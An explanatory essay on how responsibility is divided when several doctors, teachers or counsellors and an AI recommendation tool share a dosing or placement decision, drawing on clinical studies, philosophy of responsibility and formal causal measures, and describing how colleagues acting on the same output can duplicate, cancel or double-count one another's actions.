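# Who is responsible when several people and an AI tool shape a clinical or school placement decision

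## What does a decision shared by several people and an AI tool look like?

Hospitals and schools use artificial intelligence (AI) tools that make recommendations about individuals, such as how much of a drug a patient should get or which course a student should take. Usually a professional has to act on the recommendation before anything happens, and often several professionals are involved in the decision. For example, a doctor might set a dose while other doctors treat the same patient, or a school counsellor might ask a teacher before enrolling a student. If things go badly, it can be hard to work out who decided what.

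*When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025), a paper on dividing tasks among people and AI systems, notes that earlier research on AI-assisted decisions usually pairs one human with one AI. It reports little work in which a decision-maker could draw on several supporting agents, human or artificial, in the same task.

### Two cases, from output to outcome

Two imaginary cases from *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) show the parts of a shared decision. The researchers presented them to teachers and doctors in interviews.

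Suppose a school uses an AI tool to recommend a level of computer science course for each student, and it recommends the introductory course for a girl with middling test scores. The counsellor who works with the tool asks the girl's computer science teacher about her. The teacher knows that she has been writing small games at home for two years, and the counsellor enrols her in the intermediate course. By winter, she may be doing well or thinking of dropping the subject.

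The *output* is whatever the AI tool produces, in this case the recommendation of the introductory course. The *decision* is the counsellor's choice of the intermediate course, and the *outcome* is how the girl gets on. The counsellor is the *user*, the person who works directly with the tool and makes choices with it. The teacher never opened the tool but changed the decision, and so is a *participant*, a term for anyone, including a user, whose judgment or action influences the decision.

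*Placement* means assigning a student to a course, programme or school, or a patient to a level or site of care. In a report on AI in urban school districts, USC Rossier (2026), the education school of the University of Southern California, counts placement among the high-stakes uses of AI because the tool can shape a student's opportunities.

In the other case, an attending physician, the senior doctor in charge of a patient's care, uses an AI tool to decide on drug doses in a large hospital. The patient's other doctors are participants because they also prescribe, and the attending physician's dose has to fit with their orders. Mansi and colleagues illustrate their terms with penicillin. The tool recommends 30 mg (output), the doctor prescribes 50 mg (decision), and the patient's pain eases (outcome). These numbers are only for illustration, since real oral doses run to hundreds of milligrams.

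*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that is close to the hospital case. It involved 149 diabetic inpatients at three Chinese hospitals. For half of the patients, software read the hospital record and calculated insulin doses for the next 24 hours, and doctors reviewed the doses on their morning rounds. For the other half, senior specialists set the doses. Blood sugar stayed in the target range 76.4% of the time with the software and 73.6% without it, which established that the software-guided doses were not inferior.

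The doctors adopted 752 of the 760 recommendations and departed from the other eight. A doctor still made the decision in each of the 752 cases, at least formally, but nobody can tell from the count alone whether the doctor checked the recommendation carefully or simply approved it.

The trial also left out much of what makes the hospital case difficult. The patients' other diabetes drugs stayed the same for the five days, and the researchers excluded anyone who had surgery during the stay. They list patients on corticosteroids among those the study did not account for. These drugs raise blood sugar, and on a general ward the doctor who prescribes them may well not be the one who sets the insulin.

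The design of a screen can make it hard to tell a tool's output from a decision. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a study in acute care, used two mock versions of an alert about a patient's intravenous fluid. One had an "accept" button and a "reject" button. The other showed that the system had already ordered a different fluid, and a clinician who disagreed had to cancel the order. If nobody looks at the second version, the patient gets a new fluid that no person decided on.

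The last term, *decision right*, means recognised authority to make, veto or reverse a particular decision. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that include AI systems, uses the term "authority" for a similar concept. There it means permission to turn a recommendation into a consequential decision, and it applies to specific actions. This concept also fits hospitals well, where the attending physician may have the right to set one drug's dose but no say over another drug that a kidney specialist ordered.

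The same framework separates authority from influence. Someone who controls which options and evidence come up can shape a decision without having the power to approve it. The teacher in the school case has this kind of influence but no decision right unless a school rule grants one.

A person's right to decide can also be weaker in practice than on paper. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of AI at work in three domains, found that evaluating and overriding the AI's output was part of normal practice in healthcare. In other jobs, the organisation expected workers to follow the output and to justify any departure from it. A counsellor who must write a memo each time they override the tool has the same formal right to do so as one who needn't, but will probably use it less.

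### Who sees the output and who can change the result

People can share a decision in at least four ways. They may consult and leave the choice to one of them, act one after another, act in parallel, or meet and decide together.

In the school case, one person decides after consulting others. The counsellor sees the AI tool's output, and the teacher hears of it only if the counsellor brings it up. Only the counsellor can change the enrolment.

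The student, rather than a member of staff, may make the final decision. *How does course recommendation impact student outcomes?* (2025) describes a university where new students complete in-house tests and a questionnaire about their writing, receive a recommended writing course and discuss it with an adviser. The adviser can try to persuade them, but they can enrol in whichever course they like. The recommendation is based on thresholds that the students don't know, and the study does not describe it as AI.

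Hospital pharmacists often act as advisers. *Following the (e-)Medication List From Pre-Admission to After Discharge at Norwegian Hospitals* describes clinical pharmacists who review patients' drug lists and can suggest changes but rely on a doctor to make them.

The person who sees the output first may even have no right to act on it. *Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression* describes a planned system that gives its advice to the patient, who takes it to a clinician. Only the patient's main mental health clinician can change the prescription, and only after a visit. The clinician depends on the patient to pass on the output, just as the teacher in the school case depends on the counsellor.

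**People act in sequence.** Emergency departments work this way. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that helps triage nurses in three American emergency departments sort arriving patients by urgency. A nurse enters the patient's details, and within seconds the tool displays a recommended level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, with reasons in plain language. The nurse may assign a different level.

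Based on that level, the most urgent patients go straight to evaluation and many of the least urgent go to a fast-track area, while those in the middle typically wait longer. Assigning the level is therefore a placement decision, and the nurse makes it before a doctor in the fast-track area meets the patient.

After the departments introduced the tool, the share of visits at the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. The size of the tool's effect is uncertain because this was a before-and-after comparison and the lead author works for the company Danaher Diagnostics. But such a shift changes which patients each later clinician sees, even if that clinician never looks at the tool's output.

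People who act late in a decision process can change only what reaches them. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) gives a hiring example in which an AI system ranks the applicants and a manager chooses from those above a cut-off. The manager makes a real decision and has the authority to make it, but the applicants below the cut-off are removed before any human sees them.

The school case could easily turn into this. If the tool gave the counsellor only a list of students it rated ready for the intermediate course, the girl who writes games at home would not be on it, and nobody would think to ask her teacher.

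**People act in parallel.** In the hospital case, each doctor sees the record, and perhaps an AI output about the drug they are prescribing. Each can change their own prescription. The patient takes all the drugs together, and possibly nobody has decided on the combination.

A decision shared by several people can go wrong even without an AI tool. In *Towards understanding and improving medication safety for patients with mental illness*, a carer describes two general practitioners who advised different doses of the same psychiatric drug. The family asked somebody else and "had to go with the majority basically".

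In interviews for *Informational continuity of medication management in transitions of care*, GPs and their staff complained that hospital doctors prescribed drugs the patient already had, or made changes that the GPs thought unnecessary or harmful. One GP spoke of patients who go into hospital on 10 medications and come out on 15. The hospital side complained that GPs did not welcome its suggestions. The interviews are good evidence that the problem exists, but they give little indication of how common it is.

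People and AI tools working in parallel may start from different facts. In the Norwegian hospitals, the digital system might list no medications for a patient while the paper list showed 14. An AI dosing tool that read only the digital record would miss all 14.

**A group decides in a meeting.** The standard example is the tumour board, a regular meeting of specialists who recommend treatment for cancer patients. *Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards* describes one at a hospital in Van, Turkey. Oncologists, radiologists, pathologists, surgeons and nuclear medicine specialists attend. The patient's doctor circulates the case a week ahead, and the board decides by consensus. In a meeting, everyone can see an AI tool's output at the same time, and the group decides together whether to change its recommendation.

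The timing of the AI tool's output matters a lot. Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, tried two language models on the cases of 17 patients at a board in Mainz, Germany. The models wrote their recommendations before the meeting, but the board saw them only after it had discussed each case as usual and reached a decision. The ethics committee required this order and allowed the board to revise a decision only if a model's output revealed something the members had overlooked or misjudged.

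That happened once, when one model flagged a secondary finding on a CT scan that nobody had followed up, and the board added a follow-up examination to its recommendation. The members judged outputs potentially hazardous in 27% of ratings for one model and 17% for the other. Both models were small enough to run on an ordinary notebook computer, so those rates are a poor guide to stronger systems.

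Real workplaces mix these arrangements. *How do Clinicians Use Electronic Health Records for Respiratory Support Decisions?* reports 35 hours of observation in two intensive care units, where teams of six to ten clinicians managed patients who needed help breathing. Before morning rounds, the clinicians individually pieced together each patient's situation. They made decisions as a team during rounds, then entered and carried out the orders afterward. Clinicians could use a dosing tool at any of these stages. If one resident reads the tool's output alone before rounds, the rest of the team may hear it as that resident's own opinion.

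### What doctors and teachers wanted to know about one another

Mansi and colleagues, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, work on explainable AI, which tries to give people understandable reasons for a system's outputs. They wanted to find out what users do with such explanations, and did not set out to study responsibility. They chose medicine and education partly because several people have a stake in the decisions there.

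They interviewed nine doctors, from first-year residents to clinicians with more than 30 years of practice, and five computer science teachers with between 7 and 30 years. The interviews took place online and lasted 72 minutes on average. Each interviewee first imagined being in the scenario, as the attending physician or as a teacher placing students, and talked about the tasks, goals and people it might involve. (The scenario put the tool in the teacher's hands, with other school staff helping.)

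Then the researchers showed the interviewees a static picture of a mock interface, which for the doctors looked like an electronic health record. The interviewees said aloud what they would expect each part to do and how they would use it. The study's findings about actions are therefore based on what people said they would do or want to do. The researchers did not measure anyone's behaviour at work.

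The researchers used the transcripts to catalogue 12 kinds of information that users look for and 60 actions that they take with it. Thirteen actions, such as correcting an error in the data, happen inside the tool. Seventeen, such as asking a colleague for advice in person, happen outside it. The remaining 30 are mental, such as recognising an option or coming to trust the output more.

Most of the actions described in the interviews were mental, with 2,190 instances against 200 inside the tool and 270 outside it. One doctor gave trusting something more as an example, though he or she admitted that it was "not an active verb". The exact ratio deserves little weight, because the researchers coded 737 quotations in all and must often have counted a single remark several times. The mental actions include finding out who else is involved and what they may do, which matters for shared decisions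 and would be missed by a designer who tracked only clicks.

One of the 12 kinds of information concerns relationships with other users, meaning the other people who make decisions with the tool or influence the process. All 14 interviewees wanted this information so that they would know how to connect with those people, through the tool or outside it. It does not include colleagues' experience and qualifications, which interviewees also wanted to know about.

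The participants' unanimous interest is less impressive than it sounds, because the study had already drawn their attention to their colleagues. The doctors' scenario included other doctors treating the patient, the teachers' scenario included other school staff, and the interviewer had already asked whom they might need to talk to. The finding is good evidence that professionals want this information once someone reminds them of their colleagues, but much weaker evidence that they would look for it on a busy day. Mansi and colleagues call their insights formative and acknowledge that the method depends on the scenario.

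One doctor, whom the study labels M7, wanted to know who else was making medical decisions for the patient, so as to avoid anything that "kind of counteracts things what other people are doing". M7 worked in parallel with these colleagues and was not asking for authority over their prescriptions.

A teacher, T5, stressed that counsellors must consult teachers before placing a student based on the AI's output. A teacher who hears about the placement after the timetable is fixed has little chance left to influence it.

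Each of these remarks comes from a single person, and the study included no counsellors, who might have had their own view of how much consultation a placement needs.

M7 and T5 wanted to "understand decision-making responsibilities", as the catalogue calls it. The study defines this as assessing the "sphere of control, permissions, and/or rights regarding actions and decisions" of the user or someone else. For M7 this would mean knowing which of the patient's drugs each colleague can change, and for T5, whether the counsellor may decide a student's placement alone. The definition does not cover other senses of responsibility, such as blame or legal liability.

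The catalogue lists telling another person about decision-making responsibilities only among the actions people take outside the tool. The 13 actions inside the tool include consulting a colleague and sharing a decision or the reasons for it, but none is specifically about who has the authority to decide. The mock interface may have given interviewees no reason to think of such an action. A doctor in M7's position, using a tool with only those functions, could send a colleague the new dose but would still have to ask separately which of them was in charge of the drug.

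## In what senses can each participant be responsible?

People mean several things by "responsible". The doctors and teachers in the interview study wanted to know who controls a decision and who may make it. A parent whose child was placed in the wrong course may want to know whose fault it is, and a lawyer will ask who has to pay.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses of responsibility, adapted from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart: being a cause, having a role, being legally liable and being morally responsible. The right to make the decision, which the paper does not treat separately, can be added as a fifth. In a single placement, a different participant can be responsible in each sense.

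### Five senses in one placement

Suppose the school case had gone badly. The tool recommends the introductory course, and the counsellor is busy and doesn't ask the teacher. The deputy head, who has to approve every placement, signs the list. By winter the girl is so bored that she drops computer science. The company behind the tool knew that the tool underrated students who had learned to program at home, and told nobody.

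The counsellor has the *task*, because the school expects the counsellor to propose placements and ask teachers about them. The tool's task is to recommend courses. Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system can cause things and have tasks but cannot have moral or legal duties, since it is neither a moral agent nor a legal person. They also say that a reasonable task should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the support available and not conflict with the person's other duties. Placing 300 students in a week is not achievable for a counsellor if the task includes a conversation about each of them.

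The deputy head has the *decision right*, because no placement takes effect without their signature. They can refuse the result even if the counsellor does the task perfectly.

Several participants *caused* the result. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. The tool's output, the counsellor's proposal and the deputy head's signature all meet this test, but it does not rank them.

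*Blame* requires more, namely that the person helped cause the outcome, had a practical chance to act differently and could have foreseen the consequences. They must also have fallen short of a duty, or of the care that people owe one another. The company meets these conditions best, since it knew about the flaw and could have warned the school. The counsellor may deserve some blame for skipping the conversation, though less if the school left no time for it. If nothing on the list suggested that the counsellor had skipped a step, the deputy head deserves little blame.

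Someone is *liable* if they have a legal duty to compensate for harm or to accept a sanction for it. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, harm that the breach caused, and harm of a kind that the duty covers. An employer can also be liable for an employee's negligence, so the girl's family might sue the school district rather than the counsellor. They might well lose, because a court may not treat a boring course as a harm, and then nobody would be liable even though the company would still be to blame.

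Porter and colleagues treat being a cause as necessary but not sufficient for blame and for liability. People easily forget that it isn't sufficient. NHS England, which runs England's health service, advises people investigating patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because it is "strongly associated with blame and liability". But an investigator who can't talk about causes will struggle to explain why a patient got the wrong dose.

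### The problem of many hands

In the example, it was fairly easy to say who deserved blame, because one participant knew about the flaw and kept quiet. Often nobody has done anything so obviously wrong. Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), called the resulting difficulty the problem of many hands. His subject was government, but the argument applies to any large organisation:

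1. People are morally responsible for an outcome only insofar as they helped to cause it, and did so neither in ignorance nor under compulsion.
2. In a large organisation, many people contribute to an outcome in many different ways.
3. Often none of them could have prevented the outcome alone, or none knew enough about what the others were doing.
4. It is therefore difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the outcome.

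When several people shape a decision, it is common to blame whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought that both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and later explained in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that if only the organisation is responsible, its members are either all equally blameworthy or all excused, whatever each of them did.

Thompson's approach is to keep looking for responsible individuals and to accept far fewer excuses. The deputy head says that the principal would have signed the list anyway. If that excuses the deputy head, it also excuses the principal and anyone else who could have signed, so nobody would be responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other act been enough to produce that outcome.

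He also holds managers responsible for a particular mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. For example, a deputy head who knows that the counsellor has a week for 300 placements should expect that the counsellor will not ask every teacher.

It also helps to describe the outcome precisely. A girl's loss of interest in computing could have a dozen causes, and perhaps nobody is responsible for it, but somebody is responsible for the school never asking her teacher.

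Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, go further and argue that claims of a shortfall in individual responsibility are hasty. Thompson accepts that there can be a shortfall. He writes that the harm from a disaster such as an oil spill can exceed the sum of what individuals did wrong.

A single placement involves few people and a modest harm, so their individual faults may well account for it. The shortfall is more plausible when a whole district uses the same tool and thousands of students are placed a level too low, each because a different person overlooked something small.

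For such cases, Thompson proposes making named people responsible for the design of the organisation. They would monitor how it makes decisions and change the procedure, or recommend changes, when they find a defect. If they neglected this, everyone would know whom to blame for the next failure. He admits that this solution involves still more people. He also sees a tension, because these overseers have to be independent yet rely on colleagues inside the organisation for much of what they need to know.

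### The responsibility gap

Thompson's problem arises among people, with or without a machine. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that machines that learn create a separate problem, which could arise even with a single manufacturer and a single operator. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among alternatives.
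2. The manual of an ordinary machine gives the operator this control by specifying how the machine will behave. The operator answers for what happens when the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer answers when it does not.
3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so the manufacturer can no longer predict its behaviour or check it for errors.
4. The operator often cannot supervise the machine either, because it has information that the operator lacks or because it works too fast.
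5. Society will not give up these machines, since simpler ones cannot do the same work.
6. There will therefore be harms for which it is unjust to hold anyone responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a system that looks for lung cancer in microscope images. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. Matthias argues that when a false alarm frightens a healthy patient, the programmer has done everything possible and nobody else had control.

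He considers having a human expert check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but rejects this solution because the machine was meant for places that have no such expert. Schools and hospitals usually have one. In the school case, the counsellor can ignore the output, and the teacher has information about the girl that the tool lacks. Premise 4 therefore looks weak there, if the expert can tell a good output from a bad one.

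Premise 3 does not fit every tool either. If a developer freezes a tool after training, the tool does not change its own rules on the ward, although its output for a new patient may still surprise everybody.

The main disagreement is about how much a person must control or foresee to be responsible. A company may know that its tool places 3% of students too low without knowing which students. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge because it cannot rule out any particular error. But people blame a drug company that hides the rate of a side effect, even though it could not have predicted which patients would have it. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a learning machine without proper warnings. The responsibility gap is therefore much smaller than he concludes, at least where somebody knew the error rate or should have measured it.

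Other replies question whether the responsibility gap is a new problem. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that it reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether groups can be responsible as groups. Oimann and Tollon (2025) argue in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that the problem comes from how people think about responsibility, not from advanced technology.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) lists several attempts to fill the gap, including Tigard's forward-looking responsibility to correct what went wrong and Goetze's vicarious responsibility, in which people answer for a system because they are morally entangled with it. These proposals may give a patient someone to turn to, but they do not show that this person was at fault.

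### Should clinicians and developers agree on their shares in advance?

A doctor who can't check an AI tool's output is still expected to answer for it. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, argue that this is unjust and that the companies that develop the tools should share the moral responsibility.

Smith and colleagues distinguish a forward-looking duty to take care from backward-looking responsibility for harm. They argue that a company that sells a tool to influence treatment is trying to affect patients, so it owes those patients a duty of care much as a clinician does. A party is responsible for any harm that follows if it acted freely and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Companies freely choose to sell these tools. Smith and colleagues call the outputs "foreseeably unforeseeable" because companies can't predict each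 one but can predict that some will be wrong and that clinicians will accept some of those.

Smith and colleagues give the example of a system, never used on patients, that estimated the risk of death from pneumonia. In its training data, patients with asthma died less often because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. The system learned that asthma lowers the risk. A busy clinician who trusted it might send a pneumonia patient with asthma home, and Smith and colleagues would hold both the clinician and the company responsible.

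Smith and colleagues think that warning clinicians to check every output removes only part of the company's responsibility. The clinician hears both that the tool can find things people miss and that people must catch its mistakes, and so is at fault for either following a wrong output or rejecting a right one. This argument depends on the tool being opaque. Smith and colleagues concede that it is weaker if a tool can explain its outputs adequately, though they doubt that complex tools ever will.

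They recommend that clinicians and developers agree on a shared model of responsibility, including the criteria for dividing it, before anyone uses the tool. The parties would then examine each incident and decide how much responsibility each of them bears. The aim would be to compensate patients, perhaps through pooled insurance, and prevent further harm rather than to find one culprit.

Smith and colleagues write about a single "clinician in charge" who collects advice and makes the decision. Suppose instead that two clinicians make decisions about a patient taking a corticosteroid, which raises blood sugar. In the morning, a hospital doctor accepts the insulin dose an AI tool suggests. At noon, a lung specialist who doesn't use the tool stops the corticosteroid. Each order is sensible on its own, but together they leave the patient with too much insulin, and overnight the patient's blood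 sugar falls dangerously low.

All three parties acted freely and could have foreseen something like this. The company knew that hospital patients have several doctors, and could have built the tool to react to a changed order. The hospital doctor knew that the corticosteroid might stop, and the lung specialist knew that stopping it lowers the need for insulin. The model can therefore be used to justify assigning each of them a share of responsibility. It doesn't determine how to divide the doctors' share, because that depends on which doctor had to tell the other. An agreement between "clinicians" and "developers" doesn't settle this, and the lung specialist may not know the agreement exists.

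Smith and colleagues face the same difficulty with the company. They think it would be nearly impossible to find out which technologist's work led to a harmful output, so they treat the company as a group. Treating the hospital as a group too would at least let the patient know whom to ask for compensation. But Thompson's objection applies again, because this approach either blames all the members of a group or excuses them all.

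The case for an agreement before deployment still seems sound, but on a ward with several doctors, the agreement would have to cover those who never open the tool and specify who must tell whom when an order changes.

### Measuring causal responsibility

A simple test of causation is whether the result would have been different without a person's action. This test implies, oddly, that nobody caused the result of an 11–0 committee vote, because no single vote made a difference. Chockler and Halpern solve this in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) by measuring how close each vote came to making a difference.

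One definition of a participant's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that participant's input became decisive. Someone whose input could not have mattered under any such change is not a cause and scores 0. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six winning voters is decisive, so k is 0 and each scores 1. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch first, so each voter scores 1/6.

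Now suppose a school counts one vote each from the AI tool, the teacher and the counsellor, and two votes for "lower" put a student in the lower course. All three votes are made independently, and all are for "lower". If only the counsellor's vote had been "higher", the placement would have been the same. But if the teacher had voted "higher", the counsellor's vote would have decided the placement. Only one other vote has to change to make the counsellor's vote decisive, so k is 1 and the counsellor scores 1/2. The teacher and the tool each score 1/2 by the same reasoning.

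The scores change if the teacher merely copies the tool while the counsellor still votes independently. If the tool had recommended "higher", the teacher would have too, and the student would have gone into the higher course. Changing the tool's output is therefore enough to change the placement, so the tool scores 1. The teacher still scores 1/2, because departing from the tool would have changed the placement only if the counsellor had also switched. The counsellor also scores 1/2, because the counsellor's vote becomes decisive once the teacher departs from the tool.

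The scores for these and two further arrangements are:

| How the student ends up in the lower course | AI tool | Teacher | Counsellor | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three independently say "lower" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 1/2 |
| The teacher copies the tool, and the counsellor independently agrees | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| The tool and the counsellor independently say "lower", and the teacher says "higher" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
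| The counsellor alone decides and ignores the others | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The sums differ because each score measures how close the result came to depending on one participant, and a result can depend fully on two participants at once. The scores are not shares of a fixed total, so 1/2 does not mean "half the responsibility", and it would be a mistake to divide compensation by these numbers. American courts don't divide it that way either. Chockler and Halpern point out that, under a common American rule, someone who has suffered a loss can recover all of it from one wrongdoer if the other has no money.

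The scores also don't determine who deserves blame. The teacher gets 1/2 whether they thought hard about the student and reached the wrong conclusion or copied the tool without looking. The tool gets 1 in the second row, but it can't deserve blame. The last row is closest to the original school case, where the counsellor decides, except that a counsellor who listens to the teacher gives the teacher some causal influence. Anyone who uses the formula has to describe the workflow accurately first.

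Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name than "degree of responsibility". Their formula gives a voter on the winning side the same degree of responsibility in a 1–0 vote as in a 100–99 vote, although a voter in the larger group may feel less responsible. Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) later refined the underlying definition of a cause to account for what is normal, since people are more inclined to call something a cause if it is unusual.

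### Adding knowledge and foresight

Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately, taking into account what a person knew before acting. A person's degree of blame is the average of their possible degrees of responsibility, weighted by how likely they thought each situation was. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a firing squad of ten in which one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But if each marksman thinks all the rifles are equally likely to be loaded, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

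In the voting example, suppose the counsellor votes "lower" without seeing the other two votes, and thinks they are equally likely to be both "lower" or split. The counsellor's responsibility would be 1/2 if both were "lower" and 1 if they were split, so the degree of blame is 3/4.

If the counsellor knows that the teacher copies the tool, a split between the teacher and the tool is impossible, and the counsellor's degree of blame can't exceed 1/2. But most people would probably expect more care from a counsellor who knows that nobody else is checking. This second measure therefore doesn't capture moral blame either, and Chockler and Halpern say that it leaves out intentions and the alternatives a person had.

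It does make one practical question precise, which is whose knowledge counts. In their example, a drug kills a patient with high blood pressure, and the doctor who gave it didn't know it could do that. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 if judged by what the doctor believed, but high if judged by what the doctor should have known from the medical literature and a blood pressure check. The formula doesn't determine which standard applies, so a court or professional body has to decide.

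*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, adds a definition of intention and reduces blameworthiness when the alternative would have been burdensome. A counsellor who could have asked the teacher in a one-line message would be more blameworthy than one who would have needed a week of meetings to do so.

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) assign responsibility partly by what each party ought to have foreseen. They consider a tool that decides the easy cases itself and passes the uncertain ones to a person. They hold the person responsible for mistakes on cases the tool passes on, and the tool and whoever designed the rule for passing cases on responsible for mistakes on cases it keeps. The tool and the designer are responsible even if the person would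 have made the same mistake, because a tool should always check whether a case should go to a person.

A test of this scheme on chest X-rays for pneumonia produced 158 errors. The tool had referred only two of those cases to the human reader, so the scheme makes the reader responsible for only those two errors. If the reader had read every image, 73 of the other errors would not have happened, but the reader would still have got the remaining 83 wrong.

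However, no doctor took part. A stronger AI model played the human, so the numbers illustrate the method but can't be applied to real wards. The scheme also makes the AI partly responsible. If Porter and colleagues are right that an AI system can't have duties, people have to take on its share of the responsibility, most obviously the designers. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin leave decisions made in sequence to future research, although many shared decisions in schools and hospitals are made that way.

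*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) studies decisions made in sequence and uses a stricter definition than Chockler and Halpern's. A person is responsible for a bad outcome only if they could have prevented it whatever the others did. When three participants vote "lower" at the same time, none of them could have guaranteed a different result, so nobody is responsible. Chockler and Halpern would assign each of them a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for the same vote.

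Having people decide in sequence does not always settle who is responsible. Jiang and Naumov describe American states where a prisoner escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor agree. If the board refuses first, the governor can do nothing, but the board alone could not have saved the prisoner either, because the governor might have refused. The same structure exists in a school where a student can enter the higher course only if both the counsellor and the head of department approve. If both refuse, neither person's approval alone would have guaranteed the student a place.

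*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that, for one class of procedures, somebody is always responsible if and only if every path through the procedure includes a point where one person can settle the result either way. The counsellor in the original school case is such a person. Jiang and Naumov caution that results of this kind hold only for the procedures they cover.

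It can be easier to identify who is responsible when people act in turn and see what others have already done. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, a dance team needs a woman and a man in the same colour. Ann, Bob and Charles choose their costumes separately, turn up in red, white and blue, and are out of the competition. None of them could have guaranteed a match. If Ann chooses last and knows what the two men are wearing, she can always match one of them, and she alone is responsible if she doesn't. Doctors who prescribe for the same patient without seeing one another's orders are like the dancers who chose separately.

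## How do people working from the same AI output come to counteract one another?

Doctors who cannot see one another's orders may each make a sensible decision and together produce a result none of them wanted. *Counteraction* is when one person's action cancels, duplicates or distorts the effect of another's. An AI tool can make this more likely because a single output may prompt several people to act on the same problem at about the same time.

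People can counteract one another in at least four ways, even when they all understand the output correctly. In each example below, knowing one fact about the other person's decision would have prevented the problem.

### Duplicated and cancelled doses

Suppose a patient takes 20 mg a day of a drug that leaves the body through the kidneys. An AI tool detects that the patient's kidneys are getting weaker and alerts both the ward doctor and a kidney specialist that the dose may be too high. The ward doctor cuts the dose by 25%, to 15 mg. An hour later, the specialist opens the same alert and cuts the current dose by 25%, to 11.25 mg. Both doctors wanted the patient to get 75% of the original dose, but the patient gets 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%.

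This is *duplication*, and its effect depends on how the doctors write their orders. If each had ordered "15 mg a day", the second order would have changed nothing. But percentage cuts compound, and if two doctors each respond to an alert by adding a drug, the patient ends up with two new drugs.

The specialist needed to know that the ward doctor had already cut the dose because of this alert. Seeing "15 mg" on the screen would not have been enough, because a specialist new to the patient could mistake that for the usual dose.

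*Cancellation* happens when the two changes go in opposite directions. Suppose another patient takes 20 mg a day of a blood pressure drug, and the tool flags the blood pressure as unstable. The morning doctor notices low readings when the patient stands up and cuts the dose by 25%, to 15 mg. The evening doctor notices high readings after dinner and raises the dose by 25%, to 18.75 mg, which is about 94% of the original. The result would be the same in the reverse order.

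The doctors' changes nearly cancel out, but each doctor believes they changed the treatment. If the patient is still dizzy the next morning, the morning doctor may conclude that a lower dose doesn't help and start looking for another cause.

The evening doctor needed to know that a colleague had lowered the dose that day because of the low morning readings. Knowing this would have given the two of them a reason to talk, even though it wouldn't have settled who was right. They might then have found a treatment that dealt with both problems.

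### Double counting and crossed plans

Two people can also distort a decision even if they don't both act on it. Suppose a school's AI tool flags a student as likely to struggle in the intermediate computer science course. Before seeing the flag, the counsellor thinks the student is equally likely to struggle or cope (odds of 1:1).

The counsellor should multiply the odds that a student would struggle by the flag's *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more common the flag is among students who would struggle than among those who would cope. If the ratio is 3, odds of 1:1 become 3:1, a probability of 75%.

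The counsellor then asks the teacher, who says, "Yes, I'm worried about her too." The counsellor treats this as new evidence, as strong as the flag, and multiplies the odds by 3 again, to 9:1, or a probability of 90%. But the teacher was worried only because the flag had appeared on the class list, so the counsellor has counted the same evidence twice and should have stayed at 75%. If a head of year then repeats the worry and the counsellor makes the same mistake, the odds rise to 27:1, or about 96%.

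The counsellor needed to know where the teacher's opinion came from. If the teacher had formed it independently, from equally strong evidence that the tool didn't use, then 90% would have been correct. In an intermediate case, a teacher who has never seen the flag may be worried about the student's missing homework, and the tool may have used the same homework records. The teacher's opinion then adds something, but less than the counsellor would think.

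The arithmetic shows how large this error can be, but not how often people make it. In *Human-AI teaming*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) describe earlier research that found something similar in groups. Members tend to discuss what they all already know rather than what only one of them knows, and they give this shared information more weight as others confirm it. That research covers groups in general, not people repeating an AI output.

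*Crossed plans* are a problem even when everyone has the right probability in mind. Suppose the tool flags a student in the intermediate course as likely to fail. The counsellor moves him to the introductory course. The same afternoon, the teacher arranges tutoring twice a week so that he can stay in the intermediate one. Either plan might have worked alone, but with both in place he has a tutor for a course he has left, and another student who needed the tutor doesn't get one.

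This is harder to notice than a cancelled dose. The two doctors changed the same number, so anyone who checked the drug's history could see both changes. The counsellor and the teacher changed different things, enrolments and tutoring, which the school may well record in separate systems. Hospitals have the same problem when one doctor plans an operation for Thursday and another starts a blood thinner on Wednesday.

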